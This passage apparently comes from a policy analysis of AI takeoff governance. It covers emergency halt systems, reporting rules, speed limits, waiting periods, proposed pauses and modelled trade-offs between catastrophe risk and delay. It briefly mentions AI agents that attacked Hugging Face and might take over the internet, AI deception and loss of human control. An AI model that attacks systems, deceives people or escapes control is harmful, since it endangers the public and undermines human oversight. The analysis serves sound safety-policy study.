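So anyone who thinks a short takeoff is fairly likely shouldn't wait for an unmistakable warning. OpenAI's halt system is an example of the third step. Building it may have taken weeks, and using it takes 35 seconds. A government could prepare in the same way by passing a law in advance that lets an official stop a training run under stated conditions.

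The argument doesn't justify every early effort. If takeoff turns out to be slow, an unused emergency plan will have wasted some officials' time, while a long pause will have delayed medicines and other benefits for everyone. People can justify preparations that do little harm if unneeded, even if they think a short takeoff is unlikely, but they need better evidence for more disruptive measures. Mowshowitz adds that a plan is also bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

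**One objection to early work is that it may focus on the wrong system.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying them to learn about the risks of later AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models a "gold mine" by comparison, and he thinks the same argument now favours slowing down.

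The AI Act had this problem too. The Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. But the earlier work gave them a draft and people who understood it. The objection is strongest against technical research on a particular kind of model, especially if Byrnes is right that superintelligence will come from a brain-like design. It is much weaker against setting rules for who can order a shutdown or how a company must report an incident, because those rules would be useful for almost any design.

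Gan gives some idea of how much the objection matters during a takeoff. If a company pauses for a year to do safety research and everything it learns stays useful, the best time to pause is the very start of the takeoff, which cuts the risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. In a less favourable version, half of the knowledge loses its value by the end, while better models make safety research three times as productive. The best time to pause is then about nine months in, which cuts the risk by 48 points, but pausing at the start still cuts it by 45. So losing knowledge makes an early pause less valuable here, but not much worse than a later one. These estimates start from an AI that can already do all of a company's coding, so they don't show whether research on much weaker models would have helped.

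**Another reply is to leave the work to later AI.** A system that can do a century of research in a decade could presumably also design safeguards and draft treaties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this for some problems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, for example, people gain little by putting much more effort into searching for new drugs by hand today. The paper argues that deferring a problem is a mistake in several other cases:

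- **The problem arrives before the help does.** A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country. If it succeeded, it would probably control the later superintelligence too, so nobody could use that system to restore the old balance of power.
- **The opportunity closes.** Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. The paper also expects major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last important one has lasted for nearly sixty years.
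- **The solution needs people's time.** Officials have to learn the subject, institutions have to hire staff, and political leaders usually hold office for years. AI may not speed any of this up very much.

Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will get superintelligence first. Suppose the United States and China each have some chance. Most leaders would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power to a 20% chance of having all of it, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. Both countries could therefore agree now to share the benefits, but once one of them has superintelligence, it has much less reason to sign.

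Even getting help from later AI takes preparation. Security and procurement rules often prevent civil servants who work on sensitive matters in the United States and Britain from using the most powerful publicly available models. A government that waited until the takeoff to change those rules could spend much of its reaction time getting approval to use the models. It would also need reason to trust their advice, and Chan and colleagues describe reliable AI oversight of other AI as an unsolved problem.

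The paper argues convincingly against deferring everything, but its argument still allows a lot of work to wait. It makes most sense to start now on jobs that depend on slow human institutions and to defer technical problems whose solutions people will be able to check. Alignment is hard to classify because it is a technical problem that people need to make progress on before they can safely hand it over to AI.

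### Reporting and speed limits

Some proposals for gaining time speed up the response. Better reporting lets people notice sooner, and rules written in advance let them decide faster. Other proposals limit AI development, which leaves more time to respond.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, recommend a mixture of these. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their methods are improving and whether chips or long training runs are slowing them down. They would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AIs that do research, which would improve estimates of whether an intelligence explosion can sustain itself. Governments could place auditors inside the companies, much as American regulators station inspectors at nuclear plants.

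Reporting doesn't slow AI progress, so the paper also suggests limiting how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, calls this a "speed limit on capabilities growth". Governments could require developers to run automated research on isolated networks, and could prepare ways to shut down particular research jobs in a data centre without turning off everything else.

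Chan and colleagues recognise that a government could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing down every company except its favourite. Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. A speed limit would also require a way to measure how fast AI is improving, but researchers have no agreed unit of ability, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up varied a lot with the method of analysis.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

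On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would need safeguards in place before each further step. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as people became more confident in the safeguards and as human abilities grew.

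A speed limit lets AI advance at a fixed pace whether or not safety research succeeds. Altman and Brockman's kind of limit would stop progress until somebody could show that the next step was safe, which could add years if the problem proved hard, or almost no time if the companies were easily satisfied. Any such limit also needs a way to measure progress. Perplexity, which Pachocki has suggested, doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still produce a much more capable model.

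Agreements between competitors also raise legal problems. Altman had already backed Amodei's call for slower development, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. Needing that support might be an advantage, because a government can impose a limit on companies that would never agree to one.

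### Amodei's plan for pacing AI

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, democratic countries and their companies would then agree on limits, and they would also try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He considered the matter urgent because, within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

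In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere chief executive would have a strong financial interest in rules that preserved the company's lead. Using outside evaluators only partly addresses this objection, because Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from METR's report.

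In November, Amodei moved further towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His main mechanism is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Landymore reports that it also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work.

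A waiting period limits how short each round of improvement can be, and Ord thought the length of these rounds mattered most. If every round takes at least 90 days, there can be only about four a year, however good AI becomes at research. The rule would be weaker if companies could make many small improvements without any of them counting as a significantly more capable model.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much delay each measure would cause. If the longer waiting period started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. That would lengthen the interval between the two milestones by very roughly one and a half to three months. The 14-day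 version would delay the milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept it throughout the takeoff.

The six-week delay in pretraining would add only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research would continue in the meantime, so it would recover most of the lost progress. Judging by the records above, even the longer waiting period would give a government time for an emergency decision but not for a new law.

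### The call for a pause

The AI Futures Project therefore wants much more. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

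Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, values its benefits and believes that companies can develop it safely. Lifland answers that, even with AI's help, nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. If safety takes many years of work, the American lead over China is too short to allow for it, so an international agreement becomes necessary.

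They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, companies in democratic countries might be able to slow down without losing the lead. If it takes ten years, a slowdown without China either ends too early or gives China the lead. Neither side can prove its estimate, because nobody has yet made a superintelligence safe.

Hardware built up during a pause could also make progress faster afterwards. How much that matters depends on the rules for restarting, so a pause needs a plan for its end. Verification would be difficult too, because inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than they can check whether the researchers inside it are making models safer or more capable.

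### Whether a regulator can limit both risk and delay

Gan asks what a government could promise about slowing AI if it doesn't know how productive safety research will be. It might want to promise a risk ceiling, a maximum chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, and a deadline, so that no level of ability arrives more than a certain number of months late and a rival can't overtake. Gan's worked example uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, which include a 75% chance of catastrophe over an eighteen-month takeoff at full speed.

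In the example, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody had done any safety research. The company therefore has to halve the danger nearly six times. With all of its computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity. If *a* is actual productivity as a fraction of that assumption, then

minimum months of safety research ≈ 17.2 / *a*

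The deadline allows 12 months of delay on top of the 18-month takeoff, or 30 months altogether. So if *a* is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, the government can't keep both promises under any rule and would have to accept more risk or more delay.

A workable plan needs somewhat better odds, because the company also has to do the research that makes its models more capable. In Gan's most cautious version, the company spends the first year entirely on safety, then repeats the original eighteen months while putting all its spare computing power into safety. It keeps both promises if *a* is at least 0.69. Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of five years of service. A real company would struggle to survive this without outside money.

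Even a ceiling on monthly risk that works may allow a high total risk. The ceiling in the example is about 4.8% a month. If the risk stayed at that level for 30 months, the total would reach 77%, slightly more than the original 75%. The cautious plan has a total risk of only 8% when *a* is 0.69, because its monthly risk is below the ceiling for most of that time. A government that cared mainly about total risk would do better to limit it directly.

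Gan also finds that slowing down can increase the risk if safety research doesn't work. One example is a rule that makes companies do research with older models, which is similar to Amodei's waiting period but with a lag of 21 months instead of two or three. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, because it lengthens the end of the takeoff, when the models are most dangerous. Across ten versions with different assumptions about safety research, the rule's effect ranges from an increase of 12 points to a decrease of 36. A pause near the start that moves computing power into safety research lowers the risk in all ten, by 21 to 68 points.

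All these percentages still rest on the AI Futures Project's guesses. The ceiling would also require outside assessors to estimate a monthly chance of catastrophe, which they can't yet do reliably. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research. Regulators could at least count chips, although companies might argue about which work qualified as research.

In Gan's model, on the full-speed path, an extra month at the usual level of safety research lowers the total risk until nearly sixteen months into the takeoff. After that, it raises the risk, because the company is by then running a model so dangerous that another month of running it adds more risk than the research removes. A government that waited for overwhelming evidence might start its pause at that point. But this result assumes that the company keeps its newest model running. If it could go back to an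 older, safer one during the pause, even a late pause might be worthwhile.
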